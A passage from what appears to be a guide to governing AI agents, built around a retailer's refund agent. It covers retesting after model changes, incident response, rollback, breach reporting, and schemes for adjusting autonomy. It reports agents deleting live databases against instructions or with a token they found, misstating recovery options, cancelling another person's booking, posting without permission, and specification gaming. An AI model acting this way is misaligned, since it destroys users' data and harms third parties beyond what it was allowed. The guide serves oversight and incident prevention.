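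It makes sense that GovTech started with trained employees and left contractors until last, but the employees are probably more careful, so a first phase with few problems doesn't show that the last will have few. IMDA reports no error counts from the first phase and no threshold that GovTech had to meet before starting the second, so other companies can copy the order of release but can't tell what standard of evidence GovTech used.

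### Which changes call for new tests

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested. IMDA advises companies to define what triggers a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, a full governance review for model updates or changes to autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions.

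Grading reviews by risk is sensible, but a prompt change is not always minor. Replacing "may refund" with "should refund" could affect every claim the agent handles. A small change to a tool can do as much damage. If the payment system switches from pounds to pence and the agent still enters amounts in pounds, the customer owed £35 for a cracked kettle will receive 35p. New data can matter too, for example when the retailer starts selling furniture and the agent has to judge photographs of scratched tables.

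Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which changes are harmless, so the retailer should run a fixed set of automated tests after every change. It can reserve slower work, such as writing new test cases and running the agent in shadow mode again, for changes to the model, the tools or the kind of claim.

Changing an agent's model deserves this caution. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a live application, 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. For 70%, the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, explains that engineers tailor an application to its first model,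 and a new one may simply behave differently.

An agent's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training. Its success rate on simulated banking support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant. Testers can separate real declines from noise by running both versions several times on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does.

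### What survives a model upgrade

Suppose the refund agent has made 3,000 correct refunds when the retailer changes the model. The tests of the gateway remain valid, because its code blocks a £500 refund whichever model the agent uses. The test claims and their correct answers are still useful. The reviewers' detection rate is less certain, since the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The 3,000 correct refunds are evidence about the old model, so the retailer should not count them towards the new model's record.

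The retailer can still use the 3,000 old claims to test the new model with little review. If it has confirmed the right answer to each claim, it can run the new model on all of them and examine only those where the two models' answers differ. If they differ on 60 claims and the new model is wrong on six of those, its error rate on the old claims is 0.2%, double the retailer's target.

If the new model asks a question during this replay that the old one did not, the stored conversation has no reply to it. Developers who adjust the instructions until the new model passes will also need fresh claims for the final test. A good replay result therefore justifies shorter early stages for the new model, but not starting it at the old model's limits.

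None of this helps if the retailer doesn't know the model has changed. It should ask its supplier for a fixed model version, notice before that version is withdrawn, and enough time to run the old and new versions side by side.

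## Stopping, reversing and learning from agent failures

Tests and staged releases reduce failures but can't eliminate them. Before its refund agent starts work, the retailer should also plan how to stop it and repair any damage. Several public incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what such a plan has to cover.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

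The agent could write to the live database, and the freeze did not remove that access. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that returns a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin ran the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in an essay on agent errors.

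An AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, in an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it hit a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, which disappeared in nine seconds along with its backups.

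Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to PocketOS's whole account at Railway, its hosting company. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. It also extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

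Crane complains that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens would have reduced the damage, but Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains. PocketOS had also left its token where the agent could read it.

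### An attack on Instagram's support agent

Meta's AI support system could send password reset links to Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers used it to obtain links for accounts they did not own. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta attributed the unauthorised access to a failure in email verification. The attackers may have compromised 20,225 accounts over six weeks, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026), and sellers offered stolen account names on dark web markets.

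Meta fixed the bug and began notifying the account holders. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication. If ordinary code had sent reset links only to the email address already on the account, the attackers could not have redirected them, whatever they told the agent. This control resembles the rule that the refund agent may pay only the card used for the purchase.

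### The gym waiting list

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how a man identified only as Andrew asked an agent built with OpenClaw, reportedly running on Claude, to book his classes at an Australian gym. The agent found a way to book months beyond the normal limit. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. This agent was a personal assistant, but a company's agent could also bypass limits in another firm's systems.

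The booking software did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel someone else's place. The agent "tested" this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo it, it said it could not add the person back. Andrew later had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, which does not report whether the person got the place back.

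Much of this account comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still used the press report to warn about specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The agent found an existing flaw in the booking software, so both the agent's user and the software provider had something to fix.

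### Separating the causes

A failure can come from an agent's error, excessive permission, an unclear instruction or an outside attack, often in combination. Investigators can identify the causes by asking, for each factor, whether the harm would still have happened without it. A more careful agent would not have deleted PocketOS's volume, and a narrower token would have blocked the attempt, so the agent's error and the token's excessive permission were both causes. Storing the backups with the live data made recovery much harder but did not cause the deletion.

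Another incident at Meta shows that limits on an agent's own access may not be enough, because a person with access can carry out its suggestions. In March 2026, an employee had an agent analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a member of staff followed the advice and exposed company data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. Meta said the data did not leave the company, according to Knowles (2026) in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*.

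| Incident | Agent error | Excessive permission | Unclear instruction | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed live data during a freeze | Could still write to the live database | No, the instruction was explicit | No |
| PocketOS | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Token covered the whole account | No sign of this | No |
| Instagram support | Helped people who did not own the accounts | Could send reset links without a working email check | No sign of this | Yes |
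| Gym booking | Tried out a cancellation on a real person | Software let users cancel other people's places | Possibly, since Andrew asked whether it could move him up | No |
| Meta's internal forum | Gave bad advice | Could post without approval | Unknown | No |

Excessive permission, in a broad sense, appears in every row, partly because investigators can point to a permission limit that would have prevented almost any harmful action. But permissions are also usually the easiest cause to fix reliably. Written rules are less reliable, as at PocketOS, where the agent broke existing rules against destructive commands.

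### How common such failures are

Nobody has a reliable rate for incidents like these. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show that the Replit and PocketOS incidents were not isolated, but calculating a rate also requires the number of consequential actions agents took. The 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if agents took a million such actions, or about one in 5.3 million if they took a billion.

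The count also leaves out unpublished failures. The public knows about the Replit and PocketOS failures because Lemkin and Crane posted about them, but a bank with a similar problem might not disclose it. A rise in published cases could mean that agents are failing more often, that more companies use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

Incident databases can also preserve errors from early reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" even though Railway recovered the data. Anyone counting permanent losses from such entries would overcount them.

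Surveys avoid some of these problems by including companies that never made the news, but they usually count organisations rather than actions. The EMA survey found that agents at 65% of organisations had acted out of scope, which does not give a failure rate per agent. A company that runs more agents is also more likely to report at least one incident, even if each agent is just as reliable.

Incident databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. To learn how often its own agent fails, the retailer should record every incident and near miss, along with the number of claims handled.

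### Detecting a failure and stopping the agent

The retailer should detect the failure, stop the agent and any sub-agents, revoke their credentials and preserve the logs. It can then reverse the damage, tell those affected, find the cause and decide whether to put the agent back into use. Some steps will overlap, since revoking a credential may be the quickest way to stop an agent.

Fast detection would have helped many of the Instagram users, because the attack lasted for weeks. PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds, so only a control that acted before or during the deletion, such as a token with narrower permissions or a delay, could have saved it.

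The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the retailer could block payments if refunds in any hour reach three times the usual number. The faulty policy update described earlier cost it £40,000 in a day. If refunds arrive evenly over 24 hours, stopping the agent after one hour would limit that loss to about £1,700. A fault that leaves the number of refunds unchanged would need a different alarm, such as one based on their total value or on sampled checks.

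Stopping the main agent may leave its sub-agents running. If the refund agent has started 20 sub-agents after a warehouse fire, the retailer needs a record of each one and the work it has queued. The gateway should be able to block the whole group at once.

Stopping an agent abruptly can do damage. Suppose an agent pays a £35 refund, and someone shuts it down before it marks the claim as settled. An employee who later finds the open claim may pay it again. To prevent this, the payment system can give each claim a unique reference and reject a second payment with the same reference. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave both the old and new databases incomplete.

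If the fault is minor, the retailer can let the agent finish its current claims while accepting no new ones. If the payments are wrong, the gateway should block them immediately but let the agent record what it has already done. If an attacker may control the agent, even those records are suspect, so employees should shut it down completely and finish the work by hand.

### Securing credentials and evidence

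Revoking the agent's own credentials is not always enough. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, so disabling the agent's identity would have left the token working. After an incident, the retailer should also replace any key the agent could have read. In the Instagram case, blocking the support agent would have stopped new resets but left attackers in the accounts they had already taken over.

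The retailer should copy the logs before it starts repairs. According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback discards the conversation with the agent as well as changes to the database. A developer who rushed to restore the data could lose the record of what the agent did. The six agencies advise companies to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. The retailer's copy should include the agent's instructions, model version, memory and tool calls, because a later update could change any of them.

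### Rollback and compensating actions

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It works well for a database that nobody has used since the error, but otherwise it removes legitimate changes made in the meantime. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its database and the payment company's system were each internally consistent but no longer matched. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in PocketOS's database but still existed in the payment company's system, which continued to bill them.

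A compensating action is a new action that offsets the effects of an earlier one. Companies need one when an action has affected someone outside their own systems. The table gives examples for the refund agent.

| What the agent did | Can the retailer roll it back? | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a customer's address in the database | Yes, if it kept the old address | Redirect or resend any parcel already on its way |
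| Paid £350 instead of £35 | Not once the money has left | Ask the customer to return £315 |
| Cancelled a valid order | Only if the goods are still available | Place a new order at the original price |
| Emailed a false promise of a refund | No | Send a correction, or honour the promise |
| Sent one customer's details to another | No | Ask the recipient to delete them and warn the person affected |

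Compensation may not fully undo an error. A customer can spend the extra £315, and an apology can't make a stranger forget an address. Compensation can also cost more than the error, so the retailer might write off overpayments of a few pounds. The Tom's Hardware report *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a loss that would be much harder to offset, because the deleted edit represented months of work.

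An agent that caused a problem is a poor choice to repair it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it. The agent may also be wrong about what is possible, as Lemkin found. Employees should ask the owner of the affected system, who may have backups or powers that the agent does not. They should also rehearse the repair, since a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

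### Telling people and reporting the incident

People who hear about a failure early can limit their own losses. PocketOS's customers could start rebuilding their bookings by hand, and an Instagram user could warn friends not to trust messages from a stolen account. The retailer should tell customers what happened, what it has reversed and what they need to do, even if it does not yet know the cause.

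Some reports are compulsory. In Britain, a company must generally notify the data protection regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the company must tell them too. The EU has a similar rule, and US states have their own breach notification laws. Whittaker's account of the Instagram attack is based on a notification letter from Meta.

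The British definition of a breach covers accidental loss and destruction as well as theft. An agent that deletes customer records can therefore trigger the duty to report a breach even if no outsider sees the records. A supplier that holds the data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay.

These reporting duties depend on the harm, not on whether an AI agent caused it. If the refund agent overpays 1,000 customers without exposing or losing personal data, the retailer usually has no duty to report a data breach. Companies in regulated industries may have other reporting duties. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The EU AI Act's reporting duty for deployers of high-risk systems is not yet in force.

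### Finding the cause and deciding whether the agent returns

After the database disappeared, Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The answer listed rules the agent had broken and checks it had skipped. Investigators can use the list for leads, but the logs and permissions are better evidence. The model wrote the list after the event, so it does not establish why the agent acted.

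The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that looks for causes in the whole system instead of a single faulty part. For PocketOS, investigators would ask why the agent could read the token, why the token could delete a live database, why the deletion took effect immediately and why it also removed the backups. PocketOS could fix the first problem by moving the token, but Railway had to change how deletion worked. If investigators had looked only at the agent's guess, the only result would probably have been another instruction telling it not to guess.

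The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a company can restore one that behaved well. This helps if a new prompt or model caused the failure, but not if the old version had the same excessive permission and had never used it.

Before the refund agent returns to service, its owner should confirm that the fix works by recreating the incident in a test environment. The retailer should add that case to the tests it runs after every change and decide which tasks the agent may resume, with what limits and under whose supervision. If the agent's only fault was misjudging photographs of damage, it could go back to paying missing-parcel claims while employees handle the rest. If the retailer can't identify the cause, it has no good reason to assume that any of the agent's payments are safe.

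## Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy over time

After an incident, the retailer must decide how much autonomy to restore to its refund agent. It also needs to review the agent's limits when nothing has gone wrong, because a £50 limit that suited the first month may be too low or too high six months later. People disagree about how autonomy should be adjusted. Some would set a ceiling based on risk and keep it however well the agent performs. Others would let the agent earn autonomy separately for each task, with a person approving every increase. Some designers have software adjust autonomy based on scores. There is also evidence that autonomy grows simply through use, as people gain experience with an agent and the agent asks for help when it is unsure.

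### Fixed ceilings

A good record lowers the estimate of how often an agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't change how much damage a mistake does. A few thousand clean actions are weak evidence about whether an agent will make an error that costs £100,000, so the record hardly matters for actions that could cause one. This is the best argument for arrangements like Dayos's closed tier of IT tickets, or the six cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

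Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent, because it could override human control and they find no clear benefit to set against that risk. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints set in advance. Below that level, developers still decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, stop an agent from contacting outsiders.

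One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by sorting product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports according to the ethical values at stake. Because they did not count accidents, their work gives reasons to expect more risk with more autonomy but cannot show how steeply the risk rises. Their dividing line is also of limited use to the retailer. The ban would not cover the refund agent, which uses only tools that developers gave it, even if the agent could pay £5,000 without asking. An agent that writes and runs code in a sealed test environment is close to the top of the scale but can do little harm.

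A company would do better to set ceilings on autonomy by the consequences of each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* does something like this at the third of its five levels, where an action needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or some means of limiting the damage. The company can still move a ceiling if the consequences change. If the retailer's bank began holding refunds for a day and allowed cancellations, a higher limit might be reasonable. The drawback is that a ceiling stays even when the agent has become better at the task than the employees who do it.

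### Autonomy earned task by task

Most refunds are small, frequent and easy to check, so an agent's record is useful evidence of how well it handles them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit rule for using that record. The agent starts by watching people work. It then drafts outputs for a supervisor to review in full, later produces outputs that take effect once someone approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It gains autonomy separately for each skill, so it could pay missing-parcel claims alone while still drafting decisions about damage.

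A person can authorise the first step after an observation period. For later steps, the company divides the agent's outputs into consecutive batches of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ*, the share that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if:

*ρ*(latest batch) < *ρ*(three batches earlier), *ρ*(latest batch) ≤ *τ*, and *H* = 1

Here *τ* is the highest acceptable correction rate, and *H* = 1 means a person has authorised the promotion. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also pass its quality threshold. Software demotes the skill without authorisation when corrections exceed a separate limit or when requests look too unfamiliar, and the agent must then qualify again.

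Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible, since a mistaken demotion mostly wastes employees' time while a mistaken promotion can send money to the wrong people. But the first condition for promotion, that an agent must need fewer corrections than it did three batches ago, would hold back an agent that has never needed any. A low correction rate over enough cases should be sufficient.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets numerical criteria for promoting agents and names its autonomy levels after jobs. An "intern" can only observe and report.

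| Promotion to | Minimum time at the previous level | Accuracy required | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | None set | Propose actions for approval |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Act within limits and notify people |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Act alone within its domain |

Every promotion also requires security checks, defined measures of business value, approval by the agent's technical and business owners, and a record free of critical incidents. A principal agent that causes a significant incident automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance built the scheme into its wider guidance, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

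The framework lists refunds within limits as work for a senior agent, so the retailer's agent could be issuing refunds on its own after six weeks. If it handled 10,000 refunds a month and was right 95% of the time, it would get 500 wrong each month. The thresholds should also be based on the number of cases rather than the number of weeks. An agent that made only 20 recommendations in four weeks would have a perfect score if all of them were accepted, but 20 cases are very little evidence that it is reliable.

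*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the Wilson lower bound, which discounts a success rate based on few cases. For *n* cases without an error, the bound at 95% confidence is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 cases has a lower bound of only 84%. It would need 73 successes in a row to reach a success rate of 95% by this measure, and 381 to reach 99%.

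The Alliance describes one healthcare IT team that used the framework after a near miss with an automated workflow. The team approved more than 95% of the agent's recommendations without changes. But the account ends with the agent still at junior level, so it provides no evidence about how an agent performs once it is allowed to act alone.

### The trust gradient

In their September 2026 paper, Larsen and Moghaddam propose a "trust gradient" with four levels. The table adds the refund agent as an example.

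| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Missing-parcel refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts actions but never carries them out | Do the work themselves | The agent drafts a £35 refund and an employee settles the claim |
| Assist | Acts after approval | Approve or reject each draft | The agent pays £35 once an employee agrees |
| Autonomous with sampling | Acts alone | Spot-check a fraction of its actions | The agent pays, and employees check one refund in 20 |
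| Full | Acts freely | Audit afterwards | The agent pays, and auditors review the records later |

Each of an agent's skills has its own level of autonomy. In Larsen and Moghaddam's example, a sales agent can assess potential customers with full autonomy but only draft contract terms, even during the same call. Some actions, including legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, always require approval, however well the agent performs elsewhere.

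Only a human can raise a skill's autonomy level. Ordinary code with fixed rules may lower it after a severe regression, but no language-model agent can change it. Each skill's file stores its level, and every change leaves a signed entry in the version history. If a trial goes badly, the company resets the skill to shadow, restores the previous version of the agent's shared files and returns to its old tools the same day.

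The separation of powers is the best part of the proposal, because if an agent could raise its own autonomy level, every other limit would depend on its good behaviour. Letting code lower the level also makes sense, because the response to a fault at night shouldn't have to wait for a manager.

The trust gradient is untested. Larsen and Moghaddam propose it in a position paper and don't explain how results should change a skill's level, except after a "severe regression", which they don't define. The experiment they outline wouldn't settle this, because it compares ways of storing a company's information, not rules for promotion. They also suggest judging a pilot mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, checked against regressions and rollbacks, which could encourage a team to promote skills too early. The share of correct refunds and the losses from wrong ones would be better measures.

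*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that reviews its settings after automatic updates have run for a quarter without incident. The team gives agents more freedom over those updates but keeps step-by-step review for changes to the login system, where the agent had raised serious questions. Recording this as a team decision is better than leaving it to individual habit. Whether the clean record justifies more freedom depends on how many updates ran, since the failure rate could still be about 10% after thirty clean updates.

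### The Three-Pillar framework

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, October 2026) also describes four stages of autonomy. An agent first gives recommendations, then shares planning and work with people, then carries out limited tasks under human review, and finally works more freely within rules that auditors can check. The three pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. In practice, the company records what the agent did, can trace who or what made each decision, and controls when the agent must stop for a person.

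These conditions apply at every stage, even as people become less involved in the work. They usefully supplement the trust gradient, which describes how checking decreases but gives less detail about which records must be kept. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish hard rules, which block an action or send it to a person, from soft rules, which add a warning for a further assessment. In their examples, a payment above a threshold triggers a hard rule, while a trade in a volatile share triggers a soft one.

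The trust gradient is clearer about who may change an agent's autonomy. Cheng and colleagues would reduce oversight based on "validated operational behavior", but they do not specify how many cases or what error rate that requires, and they do not reserve promotion for a human. In their sample log, a language model decides whether the agent has generated an email, which is the condition for requesting approval. Ordinary code could check that more reliably. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

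### What an audit can detect

The retailer therefore has to write its own rule for demotion. Promotion makes this harder by reducing the evidence, since employees see every refund at the assist level but only the sample once the agent acts alone.

Suppose the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month and employees audit a random 5%, or 500. The agent normally gets 1% wrong, so the audit finds five errors in an average month. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the average rises to ten. The retailer sets an alarm at ten errors.

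Chance makes the count vary from month to month. If the average is *m*, the probability of finding at least ten errors is approximately:

*P*(*X* ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 9

This comes to about 3% when *m* is 5 and 54% when *m* is 10. The alarm therefore sounds falsely in about 3% of normal months but misses the doubling in nearly half of the bad ones. The table shows that more checks help a great deal. Each alarm is set to sound falsely in about 3% of normal periods.

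| Refunds checked | How to reach that number | Alarm at | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% for one month | 10 errors | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10% for one month, or 5% for two | 17 errors | 78% |
| 2,000 | 20% for one month, or 5% for four | 29 errors | 97% |

A longer window requires no extra checks, but the agent keeps making mistakes while the retailer waits. The doubling adds 100 wrong refunds a month, or 400 over a four-month window. A window can also include time before the error rate rose, which makes an alarm less likely. If the rate doubles halfway through a two-month window, the expected count is 15 and the chance of an alarm falls from 78% to about 34%.

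A company can detect a rise in the agent's error rate sooner by auditing more refunds, but this costs more. At £2 a check, auditing 20% of 10,000 monthly refunds costs £4,000 a month. If wrong refunds average £40, that equals the extra monthly loss when the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

The retailer can get more from its checks by auditing in two steps. If the usual 500 checks find at least eight errors, employees check another 1,000 refunds from the same month, and the alarm sounds only if that second batch contains at least 17 errors. This catches about 61% of doublings in the error rate in the first month and gives a false alarm in about 0.4% of normal months. The second step adds an average of about 130 checks in a normal month.

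False alarms matter most when they demote an agent automatically. The original alarm has a 3% chance of sounding falsely each month, which gives it nearly a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once a year. Demoting the agent to the assist level would require 10,000 approvals a month, at a cost of £20,000. The software should stop payments immediately after a clear failure, such as a refund to the wrong card, but a modest rise in sampled errors should first trigger more checks.

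### Letting software adjust autonomy

Software can react much faster than a monthly audit, lowering a limit within seconds of a surge in claims. It can also apply the same rule at any hour and treat each action differently. These advantages matter in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's networks for attacks that can spread in minutes.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives a formula for this setting:

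*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*A* is autonomy, from 0 for fully manual work to 1 for full independence. *C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the trust in the system, all on the same scale, while *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. Trust has its own formula:

*T* = *α*₁*E* + *α*₂*P* + *α*₃(1 − *U*)

*E* stands for how well the system explains itself, *P* for its past performance and *U* for its uncertainty. The weights add up to 1.

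A fairly risky task might have *C* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.8. If each weight in the first formula is 0.5, middling trust of 0.5 gives an *A* of 0.7, and the system may act alone, involving people only in exceptional cases. Trust of 0.9 raises *A* to 0.94, which is in the band for full autonomy.

The formula for *A* is flawed because trust can cancel out risk. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ add up to 1, *A* can never be lower than *T*, so a system with a trust score of 0.9 qualifies for full autonomy on even the riskiest task. When *T* = 1, risk has no effect on *A*, whatever the weights. The trust formula also scores plausible but unreliable systems too highly. With equal weights, perfect explanations and no uncertainty, a system with a performance score of only 0.5 gets a trust score of 0.83.

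In a case study, analysts used an AI assistant called CyberAlly in wargames on a simulated port. They checked all its work at first and later let it handle routine threats. False positives fell from 70% to 35% of alerts, and response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The results are encouraging for the assistant, but the study reports no values of *A* or *T* behind the changes in autonomy. It describes people giving the assistant more freedom as they came to trust it, which is closer to earned autonomy than to adjustment by formula.

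Released software already includes trust scores. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for controlling agents scores them from 0 to 1,000 (mosiddi, 2026, *Agent Governance Toolkit*). Below 400, an agent can only read data in a sandbox. It gets ordinary tools at 400, wider powers at 700 and full system access at 900. The score falls over time if there are no positive signals, and if more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the software restricts the agent until it recovers. Companies can change these thresholds. They should reconsider the top level, because an agent that scores 900 can modify the policies that govern it.

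*SAFEFLOW* (2025) would promote an agent when the estimated probability that it handles sensitive information responsibly passes a threshold such as 0.98, and demote it immediately after a violation. The system would weight evidence by risk and require stronger evidence for larger promotions. The threshold is less strict than it appears because it applies to an average estimate. If the system began with no information and weighted all evidence equally, an agent would pass 0.98 after 49 clean operations, although its true failure rate could still be about 6%.

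Software can also judge individual actions without changing the agent's overall level of autonomy. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses a classifier for actions that existing permissions and sandboxes do not cover. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once, which is good for users' attention, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through.

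### Autonomy that grows with experience

Anthropic's usage records suggest that people often adjust an agent's autonomy without a formal rule. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, and the agent stops to ask questions on difficult tasks. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* concludes that autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product's design.

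An advantage of this account is that the person closest to the work adjusts the agent's autonomy. An engineer who has used an agent for months may know that it writes good tests but handles old code badly, and can watch it more closely on old code. A company-wide score would leave out much of this detail. The agent's questions add information the engineer may not have thought to look for.

This habit develops naturally, but it isn't necessarily a good one. Anthropic describes trust building steadily, but says some users may simply be changing the settings because they prefer the agent to be more independent. It also studied software work, where failed tests can correct an overconfident user, whereas a refund supervisor may never learn that a customer forged a photograph. The retailer could reasonably let experienced supervisors lower an agent's limits whenever they see a problem, and consult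 them before raising its autonomy, but it should not let each supervisor decide how much the agent may pay.

### Rare disasters and changed models

Fixed ceilings on autonomy are the only good protection against rare disasters, because every other approach depends on evidence that may not appear until the disaster happens. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance requires eight weeks without a critical incident, but an agent that causes one such incident a year, on average, has about an 86% chance of passing. Automatic demotion after a violation only limits later losses.

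A ceiling on an agent's autonomy still requires a competent person to decide the cases above it. In the 1980 false alarm, people could compare separate warning systems. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of a £5,000 claim has nothing to compare it with, so any claim above the ceiling should reach the employee with the original evidence as well.

Ceilings also remain valid when the model changes, while records and habits may no longer be reliable. An experienced user who trusted the old model will probably keep approving the new one's actions. A trust score could also carry over. mosiddi describes scores that fall with inactivity but no reset when the model changes, so a busy agent might keep a score of 950 that the old model earned. The trust gradient has a similar gap because the level is stored in the skill's file, which a model upgrade need not change.

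*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, handles this better. An agent earns each level for a class of tasks by meeting set thresholds on a fixed set of tests, and loses it automatically if a model upgrade makes any result worse than its threshold. The retailer could store the model's version beside each skill's level and return the skill to shadow whenever the version in use differs from the stored one. It would then rerun the pre-release trials on the new model, perhaps in shortened form.

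### Shifting tasks and manipulated scores

Basing an agent's autonomy on its past performance relies on its future tasks resembling its past ones. Keeping a separate record for each skill helps. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does this strictly, so an agent trusted in coding starts from a neutral score of 0.5 when it first works in medicine. The score also moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days as evidence ages. An agent with a score of 0.98 that stopped handling a task would fall to 0.74 after a month and 0.62 after two. This is cautious, but it would penalise an agent that handles a yearly task very well, such as Christmas gift returns.

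Dividing an agent's work into narrower skills also leaves less evidence about each one. If the retailer split refunds into 20 equally common kinds, its 500 monthly audits would provide only 25 checks per kind. If the error rate then doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of errors per kind would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 a month, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A few broad groups with clearly different risks, such as missing parcels and damaged goods, are more practical.

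Weber and Taneja tried detecting a shift directly. In a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test, a model graded an agent's professional advice on six qualities. When the topics changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a realistic next step fell to 0.770, a problem that was barely visible in the average. Changing how the system generated its answers brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot used one collection of material, had no significance tests and relied on a model's grades, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

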